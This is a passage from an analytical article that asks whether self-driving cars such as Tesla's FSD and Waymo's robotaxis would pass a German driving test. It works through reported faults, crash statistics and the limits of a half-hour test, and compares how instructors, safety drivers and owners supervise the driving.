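| Crossed a solid line while correcting its route | Ignoring a regulatory marking | Serious, ends the test if it could have endangered somebody |
| Used a bus lane illegally | Ignoring a regulatory sign | Probably ends the test |
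| Gave up parking while still half on the road | Basic manoeuvre not completed | Fail if the second attempt also goes wrong |

The wrong-lane fault is the hardest to grade because Schock's summary does not make clear what happened. The lane may only have been unsuitable for the route, which an examiner might hardly mind, since drivers who don't know a town often make this mistake. The fault is much more serious if arrows on the road required traffic in that lane to turn and the car went straight on.

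The German list contains no fault for taking the wrong route, so the car is not marked down for taking the wrong slip road. Examiners want to see what a candidate does next. A good learner who notices the mistake too late carries on to the next exit. The Tesla crossed a solid line, apparently to correct its route, which turned a harmless error into an offence. Crossing a solid line to change direction seems worse than drifting over a marking once, which does not normally fail a candidate. How much worse depends on whether another vehicle was nearby.

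The bus lane is the strongest ground for a fail. In Germany a regulatory sign marks such lanes, and under the 2011 guideline, ignoring it would end the test only if somebody could have come to harm. Otherwise it would add to the tally. The list from Saxony makes no such exception. Schock does not say whether a bus was coming.

In the parking attempt, the car searched for a long time, manoeuvred clumsily and gave up. It might have succeeded on the second try that learners get, or in an easier space.

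The result is fairly clearly a fail. An examiner could excuse any single fault on the list, especially since the 2011 guideline told examiners not to apply the rules pettily and to take good driving into account. But an examiner would find it hard to excuse the lane, line and bus lane faults together, because an accumulation of faults is itself a ground for failing.

The drive was also four times as long as the minimum 30 minutes a learner spends in traffic, so ADAC's testers saw more than an examiner would. If the wrong slip road and the solid line belonged to one episode and the lane errors happened in two others, the faults would fall into at most three of the four half-hours. A learner who drove like this might well pass one or two tests in four, depending on when the faults happened.

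ADAC found that the car gave no warning when a tester wore mirrored sunglasses and looked away from the road. An examiner marking the car's driving would have nowhere to record this, because it concerns the person who has to watch the system.

### One override in Berlin, hundreds of events in Queensland

Auto Bild's ride went better than any of the others. The Model 3 recognised construction sites, braked early for pedestrians, gave way in narrow streets and drove at up to 140 km/h. The reporter, Robin Hornig, wrote that the system "sees more than I do". The system needed one override, when it misread a street that had become one-way. Tesla described the episode as an example of how its software keeps learning.

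This was a demonstration by the manufacturer. heise's *FSD in Germany* reports that Tesla offered such rides to the public while it waited for Dutch approval. Whether the single override means a fail depends on what the car was about to do. Entering the street against the traffic, past a no-entry sign, would have ended the test. If the car only refused to use a street that was open to it, the examiner might record some hesitation and let the drive go on. Both the override and the offence in Tesla's Copenhagen video happened at streets with changed layouts. Outdated maps may have played a part in both, but a learner would have to obey the new signs whatever the map showed.

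Zheng's team drove its Tesla in ordinary traffic every day for more than 100 days and intervened on every trip. The team recorded over 500 safety-critical events, about five a day. This is a broad category that includes any time the driver had to step in or the drive exposed an important limitation in how the car interpreted the road. Without a total distance, the rate per kilometre can't be calculated, and people looking for faults will probably intervene sooner than a relaxed owner would.

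Some of these events would end a German test at once:

- The car ahead had stopped near a railway crossing, and the Tesla might have come to rest on the tracks if Zheng had not braked hard.
- At a point where two lanes merge, neither the Tesla nor the other car slowed down, and Zheng had to step in quickly.

In both cases the person in the driver's seat prevented a possible accident, which is the clearest ground for failing a learner. Other faults would lose the car marks more gradually. On a small bridge near Zheng's home, it weaved from side to side almost every time. An examiner might overlook this positioning fault once, but probably not three times. In school zones with limits at certain hours, the team had to intervene more than 90 per cent of the time. On one occasion the car kept to the school limit in the evening, long after lessons had ended, which would count as driving needlessly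 slowly.

An examiner in the back seat would miss some events. For example, the car's software mistook e-scooter riders for pedestrians, which the examiner would notice only if the car then misjudged how fast a rider was approaching.

Zheng, whose post is sponsored by the Queensland transport department, concludes that roads should change as well as cars, with clearer lane markings and more frequent speed signs. Many of these improvements would also help human drivers. Faded markings are a weak excuse in a driving test, though, because learners have to cope with them too. Zheng stresses that most of the events happened in everyday situations. Driving tests also consist of everyday situations, which makes the results more relevant to them.

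Berlin and Queensland differ less than they appear to, because nobody in either place reported a whole trip in which the car needed no help, and a learner whose instructor intervenes once has usually failed. Teslas seem to need less help than they once did. *Tesla Full Self-Driving 'Occasionally Dangerously Inept' In 1,000-Mile Independent Test* (Dnistran, 2024) describes a test by the research firm AMCI in which drivers took over more than 75 times, roughly once every 21 kilometres. Nobody has repeated that test on the same roads with current software, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

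Results from other countries have been more favourable. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving just underwent South Korea's real-world autonomous driving test* (McNamara, 2026) reports that FSD received a very positive score in a South Korean road test in December 2025. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving takes China's toughest test yet* (Supercar Blondie) reports that Tesla beat all its rivals in a Chinese comparison of driver assistance systems, although the comparison included no bad weather. Tesla could rank first and still fail a driving test, but its ranking does suggest that an examiner would find similar faults, or more of them, in the other makers' cars.

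### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Driverless taxis are a better match for the test than any of these Teslas, because they drive with nobody at the wheel. No tester sits inside, so the evidence on how they drive comes from authorities, cameras and police.

The best-documented fault is passing stopped school buses. In the United States, traffic must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In September 2025 a robotaxi from Waymo, Google's sister company, drove round the front of such a bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. The federal agency NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. Waymo said the car had approached at an angle from which the lights and the sign were not visible.

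In Austin, Texas, school buses carry cameras that record illegal passing. By late November 2025, the school district had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still on the road. Several happened after Waymo changed its software in November. Waymo recalled the software in December, but the cameras then recorded more violations, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation in January 2026.

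An American examiner would immediately fail a learner for passing the stopped bus. German law is milder and lets drivers pass a bus that has stopped with its hazard lights on, but only at walking pace. Under the *Prüfungsrichtlinie*, passing at more than 20 km/h ends the test, while passing at between walking pace and 20 km/h adds to the learner's tally of faults. By that scale, a robotaxi that crept past the bus might still have passed the test in Germany, unless a child was still on the road and the examiner saw a danger.

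It is less clear whether the examiner should treat each car or the whole fleet as the candidate. Waymo's cars in Austin ran essentially the same software, so 19 violations by different cars are closer to one driver repeating a fault 19 times than to 19 drivers each committing it once. The district's police made a similar point, saying that about 98 per cent of people who get one ticket for passing a bus never get another. But the fleet drives far more than any one person and meets far more buses. A fair comparison would divide the violations by the number of stopped buses the cars met, a figure that neither side published.

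Waymo's cars also received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, watched one make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because there was no driver to give it to. Police in California could not send the company a notice instead until July 2026, so a short list of moving violations before then is not evidence of good driving. The bus cameras in Austin are useful because they record every vehicle in the same way, whether or not it has a driver.

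### The makers' replies

Tesla has mostly not responded to the individual faults. It did not answer Reuters about the Belgian report. The RDW, which granted the Dutch approval, told Reuters it would assess the findings in context.

Tesla does answer with general statistics. According to EVWire, Tesla reports 4.1 times fewer collisions in Europe with FSD Supervised than with manual driving, over 102 million km. The company acknowledges in *Article 39*, a dashboard of its safety evidence, that its fleet data do not control for weather, time of day, traffic density or route difficulty. Owners may well use the system more when driving is easy. Ten of the eleven independent researchers whom Reuters asked about an earlier set of figures called them misleading marketing, according to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026).

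Even a sound collision figure would not reflect most of the faults in this section. Nobody crashed in the bus lane in Copenhagen or in the 30 zones in Brussels, and a car can break such rules for a long time before anyone gets hurt. The collision figures also depend on the people supervising the cars, some of whom presumably braked for school zones as Zheng's team did.

Waymo has been more forthcoming. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars' behaviour around school buses should be better, and pointed out that they have far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do. Admitting a fault and fixing it is roughly what an examiner would hope for from a learner, but Waymo's first fixes in Austin did not work.

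### Human drivers do the same

Defenders of these systems often object, correctly, that people commit the same faults every day. Surveys of American school bus drivers suggest that motorists illegally pass stopped buses around 40 million times in a school year, about once for every six licensed drivers. Many drivers in Brussels surely exceed 30 km/h too. The Belgian study would have been stronger if van Waeg had also measured the speed of the other cars on the same 29 stretches, because it doesn't show whether the Tesla was faster or slower than they were.

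The objection matters a great deal when deciding whether a system makes roads safer, but much less in a driving test, where common practice has never been an excuse. Many experienced drivers would fail if they retook the test, and an examiner would still be right to fail a learner who drove as they do.

Some of the faults also differ from human ones. A person who does 44 in a 30 zone usually knows the limit and would drive at 30 with an examiner in the car. The Tesla displayed the wrong limit on about 90 per cent of the Brussels stretches, and would have driven the same way with an examiner present. A driving test therefore overstates how well people normally drive more than it does for cars, because a learner can drive more carefully than usual for half an hour.

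## What a pass or a fail proves

The testers in Brussels and Queensland had days or months to find faults, but a German examiner has to decide after seeing about half an hour of driving. That is usually long enough to catch a poor driver, but it reveals very little about how skilled a good driver is.

### The chance of passing

Suppose a car makes a failing fault once every m kilometres on average, at random points along the road. Its chance of getting through any one kilometre without such a fault is then 1 − 1/m. To pass a test of d kilometres it has to do this d times in a row, so its chance is (1 − 1/m)^d. Unless m is very small, this is almost the same as a simpler formula:

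chance of passing = e^(−d/m)

The constant e is about 2.718. A half-hour test at an average of 50 km/h covers 25 km. The last column of the table assumes 100,000 cars of the same quality, each driving 30 km a day.

| Average distance between failing faults | Chance of passing a 25 km test | Failing faults per day in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 0.7% | 600,000 |
| 25 km | 37% | 120,000 |
| 100 km | 78% | 30,000 |
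| 500 km | 95% | 6,000 |
| 5,000 km | 99.5% | 600 |

A car that makes a failing fault every 500 km would pass 19 out of 20 tests. On average, its owner would go more than two weeks before the first one, and might well think the car flawless by then. But across the fleet, these cars would run red lights, ignore no-entry signs or endanger somebody 6,000 times a day.

Retakes raise the chance of passing. A car with a failing fault every 25 km has a 75 per cent chance of passing at least one of three tests. Learners can practise between attempts, but a car would need a software upgrade to do better, according to Fortune (2015). If the same software fails on Monday and passes on Thursday, it was probably luckier on Thursday. An authority should therefore count every attempt by a given version of the software.

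The formula assumes that faults are spread evenly, but real ones cluster. The Tesla in Brussels made most of its mistakes at particular kinds of sign, so its result would depend on whether the route included them. Suppose a car always fails at one type of junction, and half of the possible routes contain such a junction. Across all routes it would pass half of its tests, but repeating one route would give the same result every time. Several tests on different routes are much more informative than several on one route.

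### A million miles without a crash

The same formula gives the distance a car has to drive without a failing fault to show that its fault rate is low. A car that averages one failing fault every 500 km has an e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, chance of driving 1,500 km without one, and a worse car has a smaller chance. A car that does drive that far without one therefore probably averages fewer than one every 500 km. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after d kilometres without an event, the rate is below 3/d per kilometre with 95 per cent confidence.

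Covering 1,500 km would take 60 faultless half-hour tests in a row, which is a lot of work for an examiner but possible. Crashes are far rarer, so showing a rate below three per million miles, roughly the rate recorded for human drivers in Michigan, takes about a million miles (1.6 million km) without a crash. That is some 64,000 tests, or more than three and a half years of continuous driving by one car at 50 km/h.

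A car that crashes as often as the drivers it is compared with has only a 5 per cent chance of covering the required distance without a crash, and one that crashes a third as often has a 37 per cent chance. If the car crashes once on the way, the required distance rises to nearly 1.6 million miles.

Comparing fatal crash rates takes far more driving. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. It reports that human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles, while Waymo's driverless cars had none in about 50 million miles. Drivers with the human rate would also have none over that distance about a third of the time. By the rule of three, Waymo's record at that point was compatible with a fatal crash rate nearly three times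 the human one. Showing a lower rate than the human one by the same rule would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

The distance a car must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers also depends on the city. Awan (2026) reports in *Waymo research* that drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes on ordinary streets 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston. A car would therefore need 8.4 times as many miles to show that it is safer than drivers in Boston as it would for drivers in Memphis.

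In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Wagner imagine a developer with 10 million miles of road tests and 100 million miles of recorded traffic to feed its simulator. A kind of event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90 per cent chance of being absent from the road tests. If there are 100 such kinds of event, about 37 will be missing from the recordings. One of those 37 would occur about every 2.7 million miles, a distance that a fleet of 100,000 cars would cover in a day and a half.

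### What robotaxis have shown

Waymo's robotaxis have now driven enough miles for useful comparisons with human drivers, at least for crashes more common than fatal ones. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) announced a peer-reviewed study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, accepted by the journal Traffic Injury Prevention. The study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, corrects for when and where people drive. Between midnight and 4 am, human drivers crash two to six times as often per mile as they do on average, depending on the place and the day. Robotaxis drive a lot at night, so comparing them with the average driver would be unfair to them. The researchers combined crash records with hourly traffic data for four counties in Arizona, California and Texas, and found that people driving at the same times and places as Waymo would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average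 driver.

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, who are independent of Waymo, used a simpler benchmark of all police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. Robotaxi companies have to report tiny scrapes that people would never tell the police about, so the researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent.

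| Study | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Worth reporting to police | 68% fewer |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million, to September 2025 | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| | | Airbag deployed | 86% fewer |
| | | Serious or fatal injury | 90% fewer |
| Waymo, running figures | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Any injury | 82% fewer |
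| | | Serious or fatal injury | 95% fewer |

The two teams chose different benchmarks but agree that Waymo's cars crash much less than people do, though the size of the advantage is less certain. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses a figure of 6.71. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, which probably explains much of the difference. Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's overall crash rate only 35 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco, compared with 76 per cent lower in Phoenix. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but Waymo had very few crashes there.

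Crash types also matter to an examiner. An earlier Waymo study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, where learners make many of their mistakes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than people did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often, but that result was too uncertain to rule out no difference. An examiner would want to know whether needless braking by Waymo's cars contributed to some of those crashes.

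Empty cars complicate the injury figures because they have no passengers to hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the more severe crashes of all driverless operators. Somebody was hurt in 66 per cent of the human crashes but only 28 per cent of the driverless ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public, but it is not evidence of better driving. Airbag deployments largely avoid this problem because they depend on how hard the vehicles hit.

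These results apply only to Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. Waymo's software also changed during those years, and Koopman and Wagner point out that repeating such a campaign before every update would be unaffordable. Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses in Austin during the same period, so a low crash rate does not rule out faults. Teoh and colleagues note that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A car that beats this average may still fall short of the careful and competent driver in the Dutch standard.

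### Why half an hour is enough for a person

Nobody asks a learner to drive a million miles before getting a licence. Koopman explains why in *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020). An American learner has to show a birth certificate as well as pass a test, and he regards that as the part of licensing that people overlook. Being 16 stands in for abilities that no examiner checks:

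- coping with ambiguous situations
- noticing when a situation has become unpredictable, and growing more cautious
- understanding consequences and taking responsibility for them
- doing something reasonable when the completely unexpected happens

The driving test only has to confirm that a fairly mature person has learned the basic skills, and society trusts that person to work out the rest. This is why a twelve-year-old who drove perfectly would still not get a licence. Koopman argues that a car can pass the test without any of that maturity. He adds that machine learning is notoriously bad at detecting situations it cannot handle, whereas a sensible person would slow down in them.

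The driving test leaves out most emergencies. Koopman mentions skids, burst tyres and failing brakes, and suggests that few candidates have another car run a red light in front of them during the test, though he did. He accepts that failing a driving test would be a real problem for a self-driving car, but he thinks passing one is far from enough. He says an authority would also need evidence that the developer had engineered the system properly, just as nobody establishes that aircraft are safe by flying them around to see whether they crash.

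One reply, made in a 2018 World Economic Forum article, is that a machine which is both car and driver should pass both kinds of test. The article called for the American road-safety agency to require test results for the driving algorithms as well as for the car. Koopman would probably not object, since he also wants the car to pass. But the reply does not explain how a test of the algorithms would replace the birth certificate.

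Licensing authorities use age as a crude proxy for judgement because they cannot observe a 16-year-old driving for a million miles, but they can observe a robotaxi fleet over that distance. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state road-safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that these technologies should be judged by "consistent data collected over millions of miles", rather than by one viral video. If a fleet has driven 127 million miles with 90 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, it has evidently handled many unexpected situations, whether or not that counts as maturity.

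This reply works for Waymo, which has a driving record, but not for a newcomer. Until a newcomer's cars have been on the road, the authority has to rely on the driving test, simulations and the developer's engineering documents. Koopman's argument is therefore strongest for new systems that have not been observed for long, which are also the systems for which a driving test is most tempting.

Passing tests of separate skills does not prove that an automated vehicle is safe either. Autoware passed several of the scenarios in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* but still crashed far more often than people in simulated traffic. By contrast, a person who handles one roundabout well will usually handle the next.

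### How reliable the human test is

If age and judgement matter most, the practical test does not need to be very precise, and it probably isn't. A learner who makes a failing fault every 70 km on average has a 70 per cent chance of passing a 25 km test, about the same as the overall pass rate in Germany. If that learner takes the test twice without improving or getting worse, the two results will differ by chance 42 per cent of the time, even if both examiners mark perfectly.

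A retest study, in which learners take the test twice within a few days, should compare how often the two results agree with how often they would agree by chance. If all candidates were equally good and each had a 70 per cent chance of passing on each attempt, their two results would still agree 58 per cent of the time. Only agreement well above that would show that the test separates good learners from bad ones.

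Results also vary by examiner and place. EU rules require countries to review their examiners every year, and Austria's transport ministry (BMIMI) compiles each examiner's results so that the federal states can spot unusual results. The public version, *Statistik über das Bestehen der praktischen Fahrprüfung* (2026), gives failure rates by state. In 2025 candidates failed 43 per cent of class B tests in Vienna and 25 per cent in Styria. The ministry warns against direct comparison, partly because some states are more urban than others. It also notes that people converting licences from outside the European Economic Area fail especially often, which may raise the rate in some states more than in others.

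Neither explanation fits Vorarlberg, in the far west, very well. Its failure rate rose from 32 per cent in 2014 to 50 per cent in 2022, and then fell from 48 to 37 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while the national rate moved by only one point. Vorarlberg also held 831 fewer tests in 2025, but even if every one of the missing tests would have been a fail, the rate would have fallen only to 42 per cent. Learners there can hardly have improved so much in a year. The ministry gives no cause, but a change in marking seems likely.

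An automated car's result on a single test therefore depends partly on where it takes the test. The same car would probably meet more trams, cyclists and double-parked vans in Vienna than in a small Styrian town, and so have more chances to fail. That is a reason to test the car where it will operate.

New drivers who have passed the test still crash more than experienced ones. Their risk is highest in the first months of driving alone and falls quickly as they gain experience. Probation and graduated licensing are meant to cover this early period. The test's designers presumably expect the higher risk, since they require only that a driver be a competent beginner.

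Software does not learn from experience as new drivers do. A new driver who frightened himself at a junction probably would not repeat the mistake, but a fleet that gets no update may repeat it for years.

### Why a fail is more informative than a pass

If an authority knows that a system makes a failing fault either every 25 km or every 500 km, and thinks the two equally likely, one pass raises the chance that it is the better system from 50 to 72 per cent. A fail raises the chance that it is the worse one to 93 per cent. When the choice is between 500 km and 5,000 km, the authority learns almost nothing from a pass, which raises the chance of the better system to only 51 per cent. A fail would still be strong evidence, raising the chance of the worse system to 91 per cent, but it would rarely happen.

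A pass rules out very bad systems, such as those that make a failing fault every 5 km, and shows that the car coped with the situations it met during the test. It does not show how the car copes with rarer situations or how many faults a fleet would make. A fail shows that the car can go wrong in an ordinary situation, and usually shows how.

A failed test reveals more about an automated vehicle than about a human learner. A learner may fail because of nerves and drive well the next day. With a car, engineers can replay the recorded scene in simulation many times, with small changes in speed and position, to see whether the fault recurs. If it does, every car with that software probably has it. The examiner's notes are then more useful than the verdict, and the manufacturer has little excuse for treating the fail as bad luck.

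Some fails are misleading because the fault has no bearing on safety. An obvious example is marking an automated car down for not making the head movements expected of a human driver. Koopman gives a more realistic one, in which a car crosses a double line to get round a broken-down lorry. Ending the test for this would punish sensible driving, but an examiner who excused it would have to be sure that the car had checked for oncoming traffic.

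A mistake is better judged by whether it could hurt somebody in another place where the car will drive than by whether it put anybody in danger at the time. No one was hurt when the Tesla in Copenhagen drove past a no-entry sign, but a car that misses that sign may miss the same sign on a motorway slip road. Ignoring a 30 km/h zone also counts, even when the street is empty. Clumsy parallel parking counts for much less if the car is a robotaxi that only ever stops in wide, marked bays.

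## Supervising the system: driving instructors, safety drivers and car owners

Passing a half-hour test proves so little about a car that somebody usually has to watch the system until better evidence is available. Learner drivers are also supervised, and German law specifies by whom. If a car cannot yet drive alone, a safety driver supervises it while the company is testing it, and its owner does so once the company has sold it as a driver assistance system. The driving instructor is a useful standard for judging both safety drivers and owners.

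### The driving instructor

Section 2(15) of Germany's Road Traffic Act requires learners on public roads to have a driving instructor, or a trainee instructor, in the car. Until the learner has a licence, the Act treats the instructor as the responsible driver, even though the learner steers and works the pedals.

The courts interpret this narrowly. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice held that an instructor who made a phone call during a lesson was not driving for the purposes of the ban on drivers using phones, which is in the traffic code rather than the Road Traffic Act. The learner was fairly advanced and had given the instructor no reason to intervene. The result is odd for safety, because an instructor who is responsible for the car but on the phone is slower to brake, whoever counts as the driver.

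Germany therefore also relies on training. A future instructor must be at least 21, have completed vocational training or an equivalent education, and have held a car licence for three years. Training takes about a year, with eight months at a college and four in a driving school. Candidates must then pass a driving test, an examination on technical and legal knowledge, and two trial lessons. Qualified instructors take a refresher course every four years. They may give at most 495 minutes of driving lessons a day, or eleven 45-minute lessons, and must take breaks.

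The dual controls let the instructor correct a mistake that the learner has already started to make. The instructor also chooses the road, so a learner's worst mistakes usually happen where there is room to recover. The compulsory special drives come later and consist of twelve 45-minute lessons, five on country roads, four on motorways and three in the dark. By then the instructor has watched the learner for many hours and has a good idea of which mistakes to expect.

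### The 2026 reform of driver training

Germany is about to reduce professional supervision of learner drivers. *Bundestag beschließt ersten Teil von Führerschein-Reform* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that the Bundestag passed the first part of the driving licence reform on 5 November with the votes of the governing coalition. The Bundesrat agreed two weeks later. Schebitz reports that transport minister Steffen Bilger hopes learners will save several hundred euros, and at best 1,000.

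The second part is an ordinance that needs separate approval from the Bundesrat. The draft, Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung zur Modernisierung der Fahrschulausbildung* (2026), keeps the special drives compulsory but removes their fixed number. The instructor would decide how many a learner needs, and would have to see enough driving to establish that the learner has the necessary skills. Learners could do some of their practice in a simulator without an instructor present, though not all of the special drives. Before the real test, each learner would have to pass at least one mock test of the same length and content on public roads.

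The real test would become shorter. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Teure Fahrerlaubnis* gives the new minimum for cars as 25 minutes of driving in a 40-minute appointment, down from 30 minutes in a 55-minute appointment. At an average speed of 50 km/h, a car that averages one failing fault every 25 km would then have a 43 per cent chance of passing, compared with 37 per cent today. A pass would therefore be slightly weaker evidence than it is now.

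The most disputed change lets learners practise with a private companion, typically a parent, before they pass the practical test. The learner must first pass the theory test and take six lessons at a driving school. The companion must have held a car licence for at least seven years, have no more than one penalty point and be close to the learner. After criticism, the Bundestag's transport committee added a requirement that the driving school prepare the companion in the car as well as in theory. Each of the 16 states decides whether to allow the scheme.

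The original bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Fahrlehrergesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Gesetze* (2026), excludes drives with a companion from the rule that makes the instructor the driver. A permit takes the place of the learner's licence, so the learner is legally the driver and the companion is an unpaid adviser in the next seat. The authority must revoke the permit if continuing could endanger anyone. The federal road research institute must evaluate the trial, including its effect on safety.

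The bill's reasoning is not quite consistent. It justifies a federal law partly by the need for uniformly high-quality training across the country, then leaves each state to decide on the scheme that worries instructors most. DEGENER Verlag's *Der Fahrschul-Profi* (2026), a trade paper for driving schools, calls it a contradiction to promise fewer accidents while allowing amateur training, and notes that road deaths rose from 2,770 in 2024 to 2,814 in 2025. An increase of 44 deaths is little evidence of how people should learn, and driving schools stand to lose lessons. But the instructors are reasonably concerned about the first hours, when a learner makes the most mistakes. A companion's ability to brake would depend on the car's equipment, which the bill leaves to an ordinance.

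The bill also creates a new kind of examiner, who would need vocational training or an equivalent education, three years with a car licence and at least five months of instruction, but no engineering degree. This should shorten waiting times for tests. It would also reduce one of Germany's advantages in examining automated cars, since an examiner without technical training may find it harder to interpret a car's recordings.

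### Accompanied driving at 17

Germany already has one scheme that relies on ordinary people as supervisors, which began as a trial in Lower Saxony in 2004. Young people can take the normal lessons and practical test early, then drive from the age of 17 with a named companion until they turn 18. The companion must be at least 30, must have held a licence for five years and may have no more than one penalty point. The 17-year-old is the driver, and under the licensing ordinance the companion's only task is to be available for advice and short hints.

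In 2011 the federal road research institute published an evaluation of these drivers' first year of driving alone. They had 17 per cent fewer crashes and 15 per cent fewer traffic offences than beginners of the same age who had got their licences at 18 in the usual way. Per kilometre driven, the differences were 22 and 20 per cent. More careful families may be more likely to volunteer, which may explain some of the difference. But the practice plausibly helps, since these beginners spend their first months driving with a companion.

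The companion in this scheme has no pedals and no training, but the scheme seems to give only limited support to the idea that an ordinary car owner could supervise an automated system. The companion joins only after a professional has taught the driver and an examiner has passed them. The young driver is also still watching the road if the companion looks away for a moment, whereas no human is watching when an owner looks away from a driver assistance system.

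### Safety drivers of test vehicles

A safety driver usually sits behind the wheel with all the normal controls, and in that respect is better placed than an instructor, but a safety driver's training depends more on the company. When California opened its roads to test vehicles in 2014, it required safety drivers to have held a licence for three years, to have no more than one penalty point and no recent drink-driving conviction, and to complete a training programme designed by the manufacturer. It had no state examination comparable to the one German driving instructors take.

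The best-known failure of this arrangement happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not brake in time. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television programme on a phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed Vasquez's inattention, but also faulted Uber for poor oversight of its safety drivers. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut its crews from two people to one.

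Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The outcome resembles the German rule for instructors, because the person supervising was held responsible for the car's driving. But an instructor who teaches alone has a learner who makes mistakes every few minutes, while Vasquez was on a loop that the car usually drove without trouble. The second employee, whom Uber had removed, might have noticed the phone. Paying two people is expensive but seems reasonable for a car with no proven record.

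Tesla's demonstration rides in Germany use a safety driver too. The terms that passengers accept, *Bedingungen für Ride-Along*, make the safety driver responsible at all times for driving and controlling the car. Tesla accepts unlimited liability if its own negligence, or that of its representatives, injures somebody. Passengers may film the ride but may not record the safety driver's image or voice. There may be good privacy reasons for this rule, but it prevents passengers' videos from showing how closely the safety driver was watching or how often their hands went to the wheel.

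Some companies have moved the supervisor to the passenger seat. Beijing allowed Baidu and Pony.ai to do this in 2022 with robotaxis that carried the public. When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, its employees also sat in the front passenger seat. They had less control than a driving instructor in the same seat, since they could stop the car with a button but had no pedals or steering wheel of their own.

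A stop button is enough when the car is about to hit something ahead and has room to brake, but it does not help when stopping is dangerous, such as on a level crossing or in a fast motorway lane. At the railway crossing in Queensland, where a Tesla might have stopped on the tracks, a supervisor with only a button would have had to press it early enough to stop short of them, and could not have driven the car off if it had stopped there. A company that wants to show that a car can manage without anyone at the wheel, while keeping a person on board, could install an instructor's pedals, which driving schools have used for decades.

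Responsibility is also less clear when the supervisor sits on the passenger side. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for traffic enforcement, so an employee in the passenger seat would not normally get the ticket. This seems fairer than the outcome in Arizona, since the company decides how many people are in the car, how long they work and what controls they have.

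### Car owners and their quiz

The third kind of supervisor is the car's owner. An owner who uses a Level 2 system has the normal controls and is legally the driver, but needs no training beyond an ordinary licence. European rules for these systems do require the driver to learn what the system can and cannot do, so Tesla makes European owners complete a tutorial in the car before they can first switch on FSD Supervised. The tutorial explains the buttons and the display and ends with a two-question quiz. Stumpf reports in *Tesla Drivers Must Pass A Quiz To Enable FSD In Europe* that the owner has to pick the picture in which the system is active, and then say whether the driver is responsible for safe operation while it is on.

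Both questions are sensible. Drivers do lose track of whether a system is on, and the name Full Self-Driving has confused people about who is in charge. But someone who has never heard of the system can guess that the driver is responsible, and the tutorial has no question about the system's weaknesses. A Belgian owner could answer both questions correctly without knowing that the car often ignores 30 km/h zones or tries to overtake in cycle streets. An instructor learns a pupil's weaknesses within the first few lessons, but an owner has to discover the car's in traffic, although the manufacturer could list many of them.

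The Chinese carmaker XPeng may go further. *China's XPeng enforces special driving test for users of autonomous cars* (Ingram, 2026) reports that its chief executive wants customers to pass a test before they get access to autonomous driving features. The idea resembles the "S" licence that the Dutch examiners considered, which might have included an extra examination for owners. The test's value would depend on its content. A good test would show owners short films of the system making its typical mistakes and ask them to brake at the right moment. It would take perhaps half an hour, far less than an instructor's year of training, but it would test the skill that owners need.

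*Unlicensed Tesla driver attempts to use the unsupervised FSD excuse* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a man in Sweden who misunderstood one of these systems, or claimed to. Police caught the man, who is in his forties, three times in his Tesla without a driving licence. He told Uppsala District Court that he had only typed in the destination and the car had then driven him. He said he could just as well have sat in the back, and had chosen the driver's seat because it was easier to reach the screen.

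The court disagreed because he had set the car in motion and interacted with its control system, which made him the driver under Swedish law. He received 100 day-fines totalling 5,000 kronor (about 540 dollars) for three counts of aggravated unlicensed driving, and the authorities will confiscate the car. FSD Supervised was not available in Sweden at the time, so he was probably using the simpler Autopilot.

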